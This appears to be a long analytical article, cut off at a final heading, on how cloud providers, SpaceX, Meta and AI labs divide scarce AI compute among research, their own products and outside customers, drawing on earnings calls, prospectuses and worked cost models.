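The growth in Copilot seats is the best evidence that Nadella chose well. At the original list price of $30 a month, 15 million extra seats would bring in $1.35 billion a quarter. Even at half that price, they would bring in about $675 million, similar to the likely cost to Azure. Subscribers may also stay for years.

The comparison is too favorable to Copilot, though, because some of those seats would have sold even if Copilot had received fewer GPUs. Nobody outside Microsoft knows how many GPUs Copilot uses. Microsoft 365's cloud services for companies, which include Copilot, have also grown more steadily than Azure. Their revenue grew by 17% in both the December 2025 and September 2026 quarters, though the rate varied in between.

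GitHub Copilot and Cowork now charge by use, which should make it easier for Microsoft to compare what a GPU earns there with what it earns on Azure. Under a flat monthly fee, each extra request added to Copilot's costs but brought in no extra revenue.

### Google puts research first

Google allocates computing capacity to its researchers first. Sundar Pichai told investors in July 2026 that the company begins by allocating "what we need to compete at the frontier" (Haranas, 2026, *Google CEO On Gemini 4, Allocating TPUs, AI Models And Gemini Enterprise*). He was referring to the development of artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Google's second priority is running its own models for consumers and businesses, followed by providing raw computing capacity to customers.

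By October, Pichai had said that this policy meant "forgoing short-term revenues". He had also said that Google's current supply reflected decisions it made in 2024, and that new customers would struggle to get capacity for 2027.

The remark about 2024 fits the time it takes to build factories and data centres. It also means that Google planned its current supply before coding agents took off and before Anthropic agreed in October 2025 to use up to a million TPUs. Google could enlarge some chip orders after that, but it couldn't quickly add factories or grid connections, so some of what Anthropic receives must come from capacity that Google had meant for something else.

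Google's second and third priorities overlap with its cloud business in a way that Microsoft's don't. Pichai said that even for most cloud customers, Google uses its TPUs and GPUs mainly to run its own models. When a bank pays Google Cloud for an agent that runs on Gemini, the same capacity serves an outside customer and runs Google's own product. That customer gets higher priority than one that wants TPUs to run another company's model.

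Even Gemini customers can't always get as much as they want. Google has reportedly capped Meta's use of it. Meta competes with Google in advertising and AI, so capacity may not be the only reason. But Google also supplies Meta with TPUs, which would be odd if it were trying to hold Meta back. If capacity was the reason, the shortage extended beyond raw infrastructure to Gemini sales, Google's second priority.

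Google has treated existing customers more generously. Pichai said in July that they were exceeding their commitments by more than 50%, so Google was finding them extra capacity. It was also winning new customers at more than twice the rate of a year earlier. Most of the new customers probably use small amounts of Gemini, which Google can supply far more easily than 100,000 TPUs for a lab in 2027.

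### TPUs in other companies' buildings

Pichai's solution for customers who want raw capacity is to put TPUs in the customers' own data centres or in a third party's, and he cited a project with the investment firm Blackstone as an example. He described this as a way of balancing outside demand while leaving as much compute as possible for Google's models.

Google can place TPUs in a customer's data center without reducing its own computing capacity only if it has more chips than it can power and house. Suppose it receives 1,000 TPUs but has powered buildings for only 800. Placing the other 200 with a customer takes nothing from its researchers, because those chips would have sat in storage. If Google has room for all 1,000, the same deal leaves it with 200 fewer TPUs for its own use. The second case is more likely, because chips were probably a tighter limit than powered buildings for the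 industry in late 2026, though Google may still lack space in particular places.

Data centers that others pay for can help Google more over several years than in the short term. If a customer pays for its own site, or a partner like Blackstone raises the money, Google can spend more of its own cash on chips. A large buyer that commits early also gives Google a reason to reserve more of TSMC's capacity than it would risk on Gemini alone. Google might then have more TPUs for its own use too, but only after the extra wafers arrive.

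A sale is also harder to undo than a rental. When a rental contract ends, Google can give the TPUs to its researchers, but TPUs it has sold stay with the buyer. SemiAnalysis estimates that Google is selling at least a fifth of its TPU shipments through 2027 to Anthropic.

### Did Google Cloud win anyway?

In August 2026 SemiAnalysis argued that Google Cloud had won the internal competition for compute and that this had hurt Gemini. Pichai's account is almost the reverse. Both could be partly right, because Pichai was describing who gets first claim on new capacity, while SemiAnalysis was looking mostly at what Google had already promised to outsiders.

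Google Cloud had a $514 billion backlog of customer contracts in July, nearly 21 times its revenue for the quarter. Microsoft's backlog in September was less than 11 times the quarterly revenue of its cloud business, though the two aren't quite comparable because Microsoft's includes many short software contracts. Google has clearly committed much of its future capacity, and it can't give researchers priority on chips that it owes to a customer.

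Google Cloud's revenue rose 82% in the June quarter, to $24.8 billion, and 103% in the September quarter. This growth suggests that Cloud gets more than leftover compute, which would support SemiAnalysis, but it isn't conclusive, because Cloud's revenue can double while its share of Google's compute falls, if Google's total compute grows fast enough. The table is based on the assumptions that Cloud had 40% of Google's compute a year earlier and that Cloud's compute grew by 103%, in line with its revenue.

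| Growth of Google's whole fleet in a year | Cloud's share afterwards | Growth in compute for everything else |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 15% |
| 100% | 41% | 98% |
| 150% | 32% | 181% |

SemiAnalysis would be right in the first row and Pichai in the third. Google doesn't publish how fast its fleet grows. The world's AI compute has been more than tripling each year, which makes the first row the least likely, but Google could have grown more slowly than the world. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of compute. When Google sells a TPU outright, it usually books the revenue on delivery, while rent for the same chip would be spread over several years. Any outright sales in the September quarter would make Cloud's use of compute seem to have grown faster than it did.

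Gemini 4 is better evidence for Pichai's position, because Google could hardly have trained it if its researchers had been badly short of compute. Pichai said in July that the next generation of frontier models would need much larger base models, and that Google was already training Gemini 4. Google released it that autumn, and it is now among the strongest public models.

But Gemini 4 can't show how the large sales to Anthropic will affect Google's own model development. Google was already training it in July, when the sales in SemiAnalysis's estimate were only beginning. Google will hand over most of the TPUs in that estimate during 2027, so Gemini 4's successor will be a much better test. One successful training run also doesn't show that researchers had enough compute for everything else. Google may have protected the run by cutting smaller experiments, which would fit the reports of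 researchers competing for chips.

Most likely, Google sets aside enough capacity for its main training runs, and Cloud has taken a large part of the rest. SemiAnalysis correctly judged how much Google had committed to outsiders but was wrong, at least in 2026, about how this would affect Gemini.

Google might be renting compute from SpaceX to honour contracts it signed when compute was cheaper, or because SpaceX's capacity is available sooner than Google's own. The rental therefore doesn't show that Google sold too much of its compute.

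### Two rules compared

| | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|
| First claim on new capacity | Copilot products | frontier research |
| Second | research and product development | its own models, for consumers and businesses |
| Last | Azure | customers who want raw capacity |
| Stated reason | highest lifetime value across its businesses | competing at the frontier |
| Stated cost | Azure growth of 39% instead of "over 40" | "forgoing short-term revenues" |

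Microsoft can put its products before research because another company does much of its frontier research. OpenAI trains models partly on Azure and pays for the compute, and Microsoft can use the results, so some of the capacity counted as Azure also supports Copilot. Hood told investors in April that the intellectual property Microsoft gets from its partnerships is free "for a long time". Google has no such partner, so if its own researchers fall behind, Search, Gemini and Google Cloud all suffer.

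Microsoft is becoming a little more like Google in this respect. It now trains its own family of models and gives GPUs to a "superintelligence" team. If it relied less on OpenAI, it would probably have to give research higher priority when allocating capacity or accept weaker models in Copilot.

The two rules differ less in how they treat outside customers. At either company, a customer with a long contract has secure capacity, and a newcomer that wants a large block of accelerators will likely have to wait. Google somewhat favors customers that use its models. Microsoft somewhat favors ordinary businesses, and Nadella prefers a broad range of them to a few large labs.

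Neither company says what share of its accelerators goes to its own products, to research and to customers. Neither publishes what it charges its own teams for compute, if anything, or how much of next year's capacity is already under contract. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether either company has divided its capacity well.

Microsoft now reports Azure's revenue in dollars, but in the quarter it started doing so, it also merged Azure and its office software into one segment called Agents and Infra. Until June, investors could compare the profit margins of the two older segments, 58% for office software and 41% for cloud, to get some idea of what Microsoft gained by favouring Copilot. Google Cloud's revenue combines rented TPUs, Gemini and office software, and Pichai has never said how much revenue Google is forgoing.

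## How Amazon, SpaceX and Meta divide their capacity

Amazon has less reason than Microsoft or Google to keep accelerators for itself, because its own models are not at the frontier. AWS earns its AI revenue mainly by renting out chips and running other companies' models. On 23 October 2026, Andy Jassy said on an Andreessen Horowitz podcast that AWS had "largely sold out all the big chunks" for 2027, according to The Information's *AWS Largely Sold Out Of Capacity Into 2028, Jassy Says*. AWS also keeps a reserve for on-demand customers of EC2, which rents out machines, and Bedrock, which runs models and charges by the token. A bank that wants a few machines in 2027 may therefore still get them, though a lab that wants 100,000 accelerators will struggle.

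Jassy's statements to shareholders also support this. In July he said AWS would be short of capacity in both 2026 and 2027, Fortune (2026) reports. On the October earnings call he said Amazon was saving "a fair bit of capacity" alongside its very large deals, according to Millward. The outlook for 2028 is less certain. According to StatementDog's *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), which summarises the July call, customers had already reserved most of that year's capacity. Jassy's own, weaker claim in October, that they had reserved "a good chunk", is the safer guide.

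Amazon raised its 2026 capital budget from $200 billion to $220 billion in July because memory had become more expensive, so the extra money doesn't mean extra capacity. AWS added 3.9 gigawatts of power in 2025 and expects to double its total by the end of 2027, according to *Amazon CEO Says AWS Still Has Capacity Constraints* (Miller, 2026). Doubling in two years is growth of 41% a year. Amazon (2026) forecasts that AWS revenue will grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, about as fast as its power supply.

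### Why AWS holds capacity back

AWS could sign long contracts for its reserve today. Airlines face a similar choice when they decide how many seats to sell cheaply in advance and how many to keep for business travellers who book late and pay more. Ken Littlewood of the British airline BOAC worked out a rule for this in 1972. Let *p* be the hourly price under a long contract, *P* the higher value of an hour sold on demand, and *y* the number of accelerators already held back. Holding back one more pays if

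P × (probability that on-demand customers want more than y) > p

Suppose a cloud has 100,000 accelerators and can commit all of them at $2 an hour each. On-demand customers are equally likely to want any number from 10,000 to 40,000.

| Value of an on-demand hour | Accelerators held back | Chance that the reserve runs out | Average number idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | 16,000 | 80% | 600 |
| $3 | 20,000 | 67% | 1,700 |
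| $4 | 25,000 | 50% | 3,800 |

In the $3 case, the cloud provider holds back a fifth of its accelerators and still runs out two times in three. AWS can therefore keep a sensible reserve and still have engineers complain that they can't get a machine, as InfoQ reported.

The last row could describe customers who pay $3 for the accelerator and bring in another $1 of profit from storage and databases. Jassy says AWS customers keep their data there, run AI close to it, and then buy more computing, storage and networking. A lab that rents a whole building brings in less of this other business per accelerator. The rule doesn't account for some small customers growing into large ones, but it also leaves out the security of a long contract.

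AWS could top up its reserve with capacity from neoclouds, as Microsoft does, but this would be expensive. Jassy put the operating margin on such capacity about 35 percentage points below the margin on data centres that AWS leases long-term. He was promoting his own approach, but some gap is likely because a neocloud has to make a profit too.

The best evidence that AWS doesn't just sell to the highest bidder is its handling of Graviton, its general-purpose processor. Two customers asked to buy all the 2026 Graviton capacity, and Jassy refused because other customers needed it. A podcast interviewer asked whether AWS was tempted to take capacity from long-standing customers and sell it to AI labs at a much higher price. Jassy said it would not, because companies had run their businesses on AWS for up to 20 years and taking their capacity would damage the foundation of AWS's business, according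 to 虎嗅网's *亚马逊CEO 深度访谈* (2026).

He was unlikely to tell those customers anything else in public. The complaints about ordinary machines suggest that AWS protects customers' existing workloads better than their ability to expand.

### How Amazon limits its risk

AWS prepares buildings about two years ahead and expects them to last 30 years, but it orders servers only a few months ahead. The servers last five or six years, and most of the agreements covering them run for five, according to 叶 in *亚马逊CEO：AI业务年化收入超250亿美元*. AWS recovers the cost of the servers in about three years.

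If its income is steady, a server that pays for itself in three years earns back two-thirds of its cost in two. If the customer failed then, AWS would still have a third to recover, minus whatever the next customer paid. Because AWS sells 2027 capacity in 2026, it can also sign many customers before ordering their servers. If demand fades, it can cancel future server orders and keep the buildings, which cost less to leave idle than servers do.

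AWS still has to pay for servers before customers pay to use them. Amazon's free cash flow was -$42.4 billion over the 12 months to September 2026, down from $14.8 billion a year earlier.

### Trainium, Bedrock and Amazon's own models

Trainium gives AWS something to sell besides Nvidia's chips. In his 2026 letter to Amazon shareholders, Jassy said that Trainium2 was largely sold out, Trainium3 was nearly sold out, and customers had reserved much of Trainium4 about 18 months before its general release. He also said Trainium2 delivered about 30% more performance for the money than comparable GPUs. That is Amazon's own figure, but customers had made more than $225 billion of Trainium commitments by April, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

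Few ordinary companies want to rewrite their software for an unfamiliar chip. Bedrock customers don't have to, because they pay for tokens and never program the hardware. Most of Bedrock's inference runs on Trainium, so Amazon can use its own chips for customers who would otherwise have needed Nvidia's. Bedrock's token volume grew nearly 17-fold in the year to September, and Jassy thinks the service could become as large as EC2. The capacity AWS reserves for Bedrock is close to first-party use because Amazon keeps control of the chips, although outsiders pay for the work.

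Amazon also plans to offer Trainium outside AWS by the end of 2027, 华尔街见闻 reports. As with Google's TPUs, this would reduce AWS's own capacity unless Amazon had more chips than it could power and house.

Amazon's own models play a smaller role. In December it released Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion parameters that other companies can download and modify. In *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026), Mike Gualtieri of the research firm Forrester said Ergo "keeps them in the model game, but it doesn't leapfrog anyone". Amazon did part of Ergo's later training on Trainium. The model gives customers an alternative to Chinese open-weight models. Because anyone can run Ergo, Amazon will probably earn more from selling computing to its users than from the model itself.

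Amazon hasn't published how much compute goes to Ergo, Alexa or its shops. It also hasn't given investors an order of priority like the one Amy Hood described at Microsoft.

### Stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI

Amazon has invested in Anthropic and OpenAI, rents compute to both and sells their models through Bedrock. Jassy told the podcast that he expected more than one lab to succeed, including these two. The usual argument against supplying a rival hardly applies to Amazon, because it has no frontier model to protect and loses little when either lab gets stronger.

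Owning part of both labs protects Amazon if one takes the other's customers, but not if demand for AI falls generally. In the September 2025 quarter, Amazon's investments in Anthropic produced a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion, compared with an operating profit of $11.4 billion at AWS. The gain was mostly a higher valuation, so Amazon couldn't spend it on servers.

The contracts are also concentrated among a few customers. OpenAI has committed more than $100 billion to AWS, including several gigawatts of Trainium capacity. AWS's backlog was $578 billion in October, so OpenAI could account for about a sixth of it. Anthropic is another very large tenant, but its share is unclear. AWS's backlog is nearly 13 times its quarterly revenue, a ratio higher than Microsoft's but lower than Google Cloud's.

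### How SpaceX became Anthropic's landlord

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, built the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis in 2024 to train its Grok models. SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026. By May, SpaceX was training Grok 5 at a newer site, Colossus 2, and had agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1 to Anthropic. Colossus 1 draws about 300 megawatts and houses more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. Anthropic also got GB200 accelerators at Colossus 2. It planned to use the capacity mainly to serve subscribers.

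SpaceX had to disclose the terms because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026 while the capacity came online. Either side could end the deal with 90 days' notice, according to the prospectus, which Willison (2026) quotes. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the total over three years, but because Anthropic can leave with 90 days' notice, it is committed to only about three months of payments at any time, or $3.75 billion.

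Anthropic's contract with Microsoft is worth almost as much, but Anthropic can't exit it in the same way, so the contract initially guaranteed Microsoft about 12 times as much income.

The rent looks high for Colossus 1 alone. At $2.70 an hour for each GPU, the top of the usual range for one-year H100 contracts in March, the bill would be

220,000 × 8,760 × $2.70 ≈ $5.2 billion a year

The full contract is worth $15 billion a year. Some of the GPUs at Colossus 1 are newer than the H100 and would cost more, but much of the remaining $9.8 billion was probably for Colossus 2. SpaceX reportedly charged $15.50 an hour for each Blackwell chip before it cut its price, and at that rate $9.8 billion would rent about 72,000 of them for a year. Anthropic may also have paid extra to get so much capacity quickly.

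### Was the capacity really spare?

SpaceX told prospective shareholders that its deal with Anthropic was a chance to "monetize unused compute capacity in our infrastructure". That is believable for Colossus 1, whose H100s, H200s and GB200s run at different speeds. They are awkward to combine in one training run because the faster chips have to wait for the slower ones. Inference is much easier, since each group of chips can answer separate requests. Grok's training was moving to Colossus 2, so the older site suited Anthropic's needs better than SpaceX's own.

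But the explanation is less convincing for the GB200s at Colossus 2, which were modern chips at the site where SpaceX was training its next model. xAI's researchers could surely have found experiments to run on them. SpaceX must have thought the rent was worth more than those experiments or extra computing for Grok's users. It also had a reason to call the capacity unused, because investors in a new share sale might worry if it admitted that a rival could make better use of its chips.

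Events in November support this second reading. After Anthropic returned some chips, SpaceX reportedly cut the rent it charges for Blackwells to about $11 per chip per hour. At that price, a chip in constant use earns about $96,000 a year. If SpaceX's own lab could have produced more than that from each returned chip, SpaceX would have done better to keep them. It may have preferred immediate income to research that could take years to produce revenue, but that is still a judgement about how to use scarce chips.

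SpaceX probably made the original deal both because some of its capacity was spare and because a rival had better uses for it. The second explanation is stronger for the newer chips. That doesn't mean SpaceX has given up on its own models, since it kept training Grok 5 and negotiated a contract it could end quickly.

SpaceX said in May that it expected to sign more contracts of this kind, and in June it agreed to supply Google. The length and capacity of Google's contract are less clear than those of Anthropic's. A second tenant makes SpaceX less dependent on Anthropic, but both tenants develop frontier models and also buy compute from other suppliers or build it with them. Either could rent less capacity once its own new sites open.

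### What compute is worth to Meta

Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it can measure some of the value of compute without renting any out. With better models, Meta can choose posts that keep people on Facebook and Instagram longer, which makes room for more ads, and show ads to people who are more likely to buy, which advertisers will pay more for. Meta can use a larger model for a random group of users and compare revenue per user in that group with everyone else's.

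In January 2026, Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, told investors that in the previous quarter the company had doubled the number of GPUs it used to train its main ad-ranking model. Together with a new model design, this raised ad clicks on Facebook by 3.5% and conversions on Instagram, such as purchases, by more than 1%. The figures don't separate the effect of the extra GPUs from that of the new design, and more clicks don't raise revenue by the same percentage. But Meta earns about $196 billion a year from ads, so even a small improvement can be worth a lot.

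Suppose 50,000 more B300s would raise that revenue by 1%, or about $2 billion a year. On Epoch AI's cost figures, owning them would cost about $19,000 each per year, or about $950 million in total, so the project would be profitable. But Meta would earn more by renting the chips out. The extra ad revenue works out to about $4.50 an hour per accelerator, roughly half of what it cost to rent a B200 on Ornn's index in early December. Renting would still bring in more even if Meta had to accept a third less than the index price for such a large block.

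Chatbots and frontier research are harder to value. Meta could use other companies' models instead of training its own, but a supplier might run short or become less willing to sell. Google, for example, has reportedly capped Meta's use of Gemini. Having its own models gives Meta some protection, which could justify research that seems to bring in little direct income. But Meta can't test the value of that protection on a random group of users, as it can with ads.

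### Is Meta also a seller?

In October 2025 Mark Zuckerberg told investors that other companies kept asking Meta for compute or paid access to its models. He said Meta hadn't agreed to this yet but could if it built too much. By spring 2026 he was willing to resell spare capacity. In August 2026 SemiAnalysis remarked that Meta could take compute back. This suggests Meta had made or was preparing flexible deals, but it is weak evidence that a sale was completed. How much capacity Meta has sold in 2026, if any, is unclear, as are the price and length of any contracts.

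Meta buys computing capacity from other companies. It rents TPUs from Google, and Amazon listed it among the companies that signed new AWS agreements in the September quarter. Meta also uses Amazon's Graviton processors, but these do a different job from accelerators, so using them doesn't prove that Meta is short of AI chips.

A company can sensibly buy and sell compute at the same time if its spare chips are in the wrong place, of the wrong type or available in the wrong months. Meta lacks the sales force, billing systems and customer support that AWS has built for smaller customers, so it would find it easiest to sell one large block to a lab, as SpaceX did. Meta also had negative free cash flow in the latest quarter, which gives it another reason to consider a sale.

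### The three compared

| | Amazon | SpaceX | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity committed to outsiders | most large blocks through 2027; exact share unpublished | all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 in May 2026; share of the total unclear | unclear |
| Length of contracts | mostly five years for servers | Anthropic: three years, but with 90 days' notice; Google: unclear | unclear |
| Dependence on a few tenants | substantial; OpenAI may be about a sixth of the backlog | very high; Anthropic and Google are the main known tenants | low, since advertising brings in most of its revenue |
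| Main use of its own | Alexa, shops and its own models; amounts unpublished | Grok | advertising and its own models |

If Anthropic suddenly needed half as much compute, SpaceX could lose $7.5 billion of yearly rent after 90 days. Amazon's longer contracts would protect it for years, provided its tenants could still pay. Meta would lose little or no rent, but the chips it had hoped to resell would be worth less, and other owners would be looking for tenants too.

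## How AI labs divide compute between research and users

An AI lab can use an accelerator to answer customers' requests, which earns money immediately, or to run experiments, which earn nothing now but may help produce a better model next year. OpenAI and Anthropic face this choice with almost all their compute, and neither has an older business, like Google's search advertising, to support it if it chooses badly.

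The firmest figures come from the prospectus that Anthropic published in October 2026 ahead of its share sale. In the first half of the year, Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion and spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Serving tokens to customers accounted for $2.4 billion, or 27%, of that spending (Kahn, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) also puts the customers' share at less than a third.

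| Lab and period | Research and training | Serving users | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion (71%) | about $2 billion (29%) | Epoch AI, from press reports |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half | Epoch AI, from reported figures |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | up to $6.5 billion (73%) | $2.4 billion (27%) | prospectus |

Epoch AI based its 2024 estimate on spending figures in The Information and The New York Times. A rough check supports the even split for 2025. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Epoch AI says this is roughly triple OpenAI's 2025 budget, which would make that budget about $17 billion. Epoch AI had separately estimated OpenAI's 2025 research compute at about $9 billion, or 53% of the budget. Both figures may come from the same reports, so the check may not be fully independent.

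Anthropic's $6.5 billion is what remains of the compute bill after subtracting the cost of serving customers, and it could include the cost of free users. Kahn puts research computing at $9.7 billion, but that is more than the whole compute bill, so it probably includes salaries. Sales through cloud services such as Amazon's Bedrock also make the split less clear. Epoch AI notes that the lab may be unable to move the capacity behind these sales to research, so it is debatable whether to count it as the lab's compute.

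### Why research takes so much

Most research compute goes to experiments. Epoch AI found that final training runs, the ones that produce a released model, made up a small share of research spending at OpenAI and at the Chinese labs Z.ai and MiniMax. A lab at the frontier can't copy a leader, so it has to try many ideas to find the few that work. Experiments also use chips less fully than long training runs do, so their share of the computation is smaller than their share of the spending.

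Better AI models can increase this demand. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which *L* is research labour, human or AI, and *C* is research compute:

progress in software ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

The value of one more unit of compute is then proportional to (L/C)^0.55. If AI assistants double the amount of research work a lab can do, an extra accelerator becomes worth 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as much. The lab would have to double its research compute before that value returned to its original level. The exponents are assumptions, but whatever their exact values, researchers who produce ideas faster need more chips to test them.

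Anthropic earned nearly $7 for each dollar it spent on serving customers. OpenAI earned about $1.50 for each dollar between August and December 2025, based on Epoch AI's estimates of $6 billion in revenue and $4 billion in inference costs. Much of the gap probably comes from ChatGPT's free users.

Anthropic gave most of its compute to research while it was limiting customers' use, even though that use brought in an average of $7 to the dollar. But one more accelerator serving flat-rate subscribers may add little immediate revenue, so a lab can serve everyone who pays by the token, restrict its subscribers, and still have good reason to keep many chips for research. Anthropic also expects its survival to depend on research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as saying that the company's core plan is to have AI speed up AI development, and that it will lose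 to its rivals if the plan fails.

### How far ahead a lab has to buy

In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, why the company didn't buy more compute if he expected extremely powerful AI so soon. Amodei answered that a data centre takes one to two years to build and reserve, so a lab has to choose its capacity long before it knows its revenue (Fortune, 2026).

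Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, reaching $9 billion to $10 billion in 2025. If that growth continued, Amodei could justify buying $1 trillion of compute a year from the end of 2027. But The Decoder quotes him as saying that if revenue came to only $800 billion, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". Growing fivefold instead of tenfold, or reaching the same revenue a year late, would be enough to bankrupt the company.

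| Growth from $10 billion at the end of 2025 | Yearly revenue at the end of 2026 | Yearly revenue at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold each year | $100 billion | $1 trillion |
| Fivefold each year | $50 billion | $250 billion |
| Tenfold each year, but starting a year late | $10 billion | $100 billion |

The argument is sound for a lab that commits all of its forecast revenue to compute, but a lab can protect itself by committing less. If revenue grows fivefold a year instead of the forecast tenfold, after two years it is a quarter of the forecast, so the lab can cover its compute bill only if it committed no more than 25% of forecast revenue. But Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue on compute in the first half of 2026. If it had followed the 25% rule and then grown tenfold, it would have had less than half as much compute per dollar of revenue as it actually used. This is again the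 newsvendor's choice between ordering too much and too little, except that ordering far too much would bankrupt the lab.

### How the two bets turned out

Amodei presented Anthropic as the careful buyer, and The Decoder read some of his remarks as criticism of OpenAI, which had signed very large contracts early.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Compute at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents | about 1.74 million | about 1.19 million |
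| Annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | about $21 billion | about $9 billion |
| Annualised revenue in summer 2026 | over $40 billion | reportedly $65 billion |
| Compute commitments reported by September 2026 | $750 billion | $517 billion |

At the end of 2025, Anthropic had more compute relative to its revenue than OpenAI, with about 130,000 H100-equivalents per billion dollars compared with OpenAI's 83,000. Anthropic then ran short of compute because its revenue grew sevenfold in seven months. The revenue figures come from *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), and the commitments come from Parekh.

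Anthropic's caution therefore worsened its service somewhat in the spring, and it had to rent compute from SpaceX at what looked like a high price. But it never came near bankruptcy. Mowshowitz reports that it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year and still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

OpenAI's early purchases of compute gave it room to grow and may have helped it offer large discounts in the summer. But it hasn't shown that it can pay for the compute out of revenue. Its spending of about $50 billion in 2026 is more than its annualised revenue in August, so it still depends on investors. On these figures, Amodei's warning fits OpenAI better than Anthropic, though investors had kept funding OpenAI.

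By autumn Anthropic was less cautious. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter, up from $5.6 billion in the second. Revenue rose more slowly, to $16.8 billion. Revenue per dollar of compute was about $1.40 in the first quarter, $2.07 in the second and $1.70 in the third. A single quarter's fall could mean only that Anthropic added capacity before it had the customers to use it, or that it used more of its compute for research. But Mowshowitz thinks rivals' models had also become more attractive, and by late November Anthropic was returning chips.

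### Anthropic's main contracts

| Supplier | Size | Start | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Broadcom | over 1 GW agreed in October 2025 and about 3.5 GW more in April 2026; $111 billion for Google Cloud and at least $160 billion for TPUs through Broadcom | the 3.5 GW from 2027 | TPU |
| Amazon | up to 5 GW; about $110 billion | first large site opened in October 2025; ten-year deal from 2026 | Trainium |
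| Microsoft | $30 billion agreed in November 2025; at least $44.9 billion by October 2026 | November 2026 for the $44.9 billion | Nvidia GPUs |
| SpaceX | nearly $45 billion in May 2026; up to $120.5 billion by October | May 2026 | Nvidia GPUs |

The gigawatt figures come from *Anthropic Locks Every Compute Channel While xAI Rents Out Its Castle*, which draws on company announcements and a Broadcom securities filing. Parekh takes the Google, Amazon and Broadcom sums from a draft of the prospectus. *Anthropic IPO Preview* gives the date of the original Microsoft deal. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports the larger SpaceX total, which covers a series of deals running through 2029.

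Estimates of Anthropic's total compute purchases depend on what is counted. Forlini gives $542 billion to $567 billion. Of that, $417 billion is for capacity starting in 2026 or 2027, and the rest is for capacity starting between 2028 and 2031, so Anthropic is now buying as much as five years ahead. Kahn reaches $750 billion by adding leased chips, and Mowshowitz estimates roughly $800 billion.

In June, Anthropic had contracts for about $10.8 billion of future revenue, around 2% of the $475 billion or more that Kahn says it owes for cloud computing. Many of its customers can cut their use or leave at short notice. Anthropic has been offering businesses cheaper tokens if they sign multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum, which would shift some of the risk to those businesses.

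Using several kinds of chip makes Anthropic less dependent on any one supplier, but its suppliers Amazon, Google and Microsoft also compete with it and, according to the prospectus, could "prioritize their own compute needs". Partly for that reason, Anthropic has begun leasing chips and sites more directly, under a plan called Anthropic Direct. Partners will find the land and power and run the buildings, and Anthropic will pay $125.2 billion in rent over five years. This gives it more control over its compute but commits it to more spending even if demand falls.

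### How labs ration users

When a lab has bought too little compute, the simplest remedy is a rate limit, a cap on how much each user can do in a given period. Anthropic added weekly limits for subscribers in August 2025, after some had kept its coding agent running day and night. It expected the limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. Limits like these restrict the heaviest users, who cost the most to serve but pay the same fee as everyone else.

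A weekly cap does little to reduce crowding at particular hours. In March 2026 Anthropic made subscribers' five-hour allowances run out faster at peak times on weekdays but left their weekly limits unchanged, so someone who could run an agent overnight lost nothing. Moving work to nighttime lets a lab serve more people with the chips it already has. The change evidently wasn't enough, because users were still complaining of rate limits and outages at peak hours in May.

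Usage-based prices ration compute by making each user decide whether a task is worth its cost. GitHub Copilot moved to this kind of pricing in June 2026. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 already came from businesses that pay for what they use.

A lab can also give people a smaller model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it moved free users who reached their limit to a smaller version called GPT-5 mini. They could keep working and OpenAI needed less compute for each answer, but a user who doesn't notice the change may think the product has become worse.

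Some products aren't worth the compute they use. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5, a very large model, from the service it sells to software developers. It had warned that it might, because it needed to "balance supporting current capabilities with building future models". Developers could use a newer, cheaper model for much of the same work. In March 2026 OpenAI also announced that it would close Sora, its app for generating video, which takes far more compute than generating text.

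### Was Mythos held back for safety or for lack of chips?

The most disputed kind of rationing is withholding the best model from most customers. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations, through a programme for finding and fixing security flaws. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and warned that attackers could do severe damage with such abilities.

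Stratechery accepted that the danger was real, or soon would be, but pointed out that Anthropic also had commercial reasons for a narrow release. It was short of compute for its existing models, and flat-rate subscribers would have used a great deal of Mythos without paying more. A narrow release also makes a model harder to copy. Anthropic had accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude, which they could use to train their own models.

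Safety was probably the main reason Anthropic restricted Mythos. Security concerns explain why it withheld the model from both subscribers and businesses that would have paid by the token, and they fit its choice of partners who could repair important software. A compute shortage explains the decision on subscribers well, but not the one on businesses, because a high enough price would have kept their use within the available capacity. The shortage did mean that Anthropic gave up much less revenue by restricting the model than a lab with idle chips would have.

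### How researchers compete for chips

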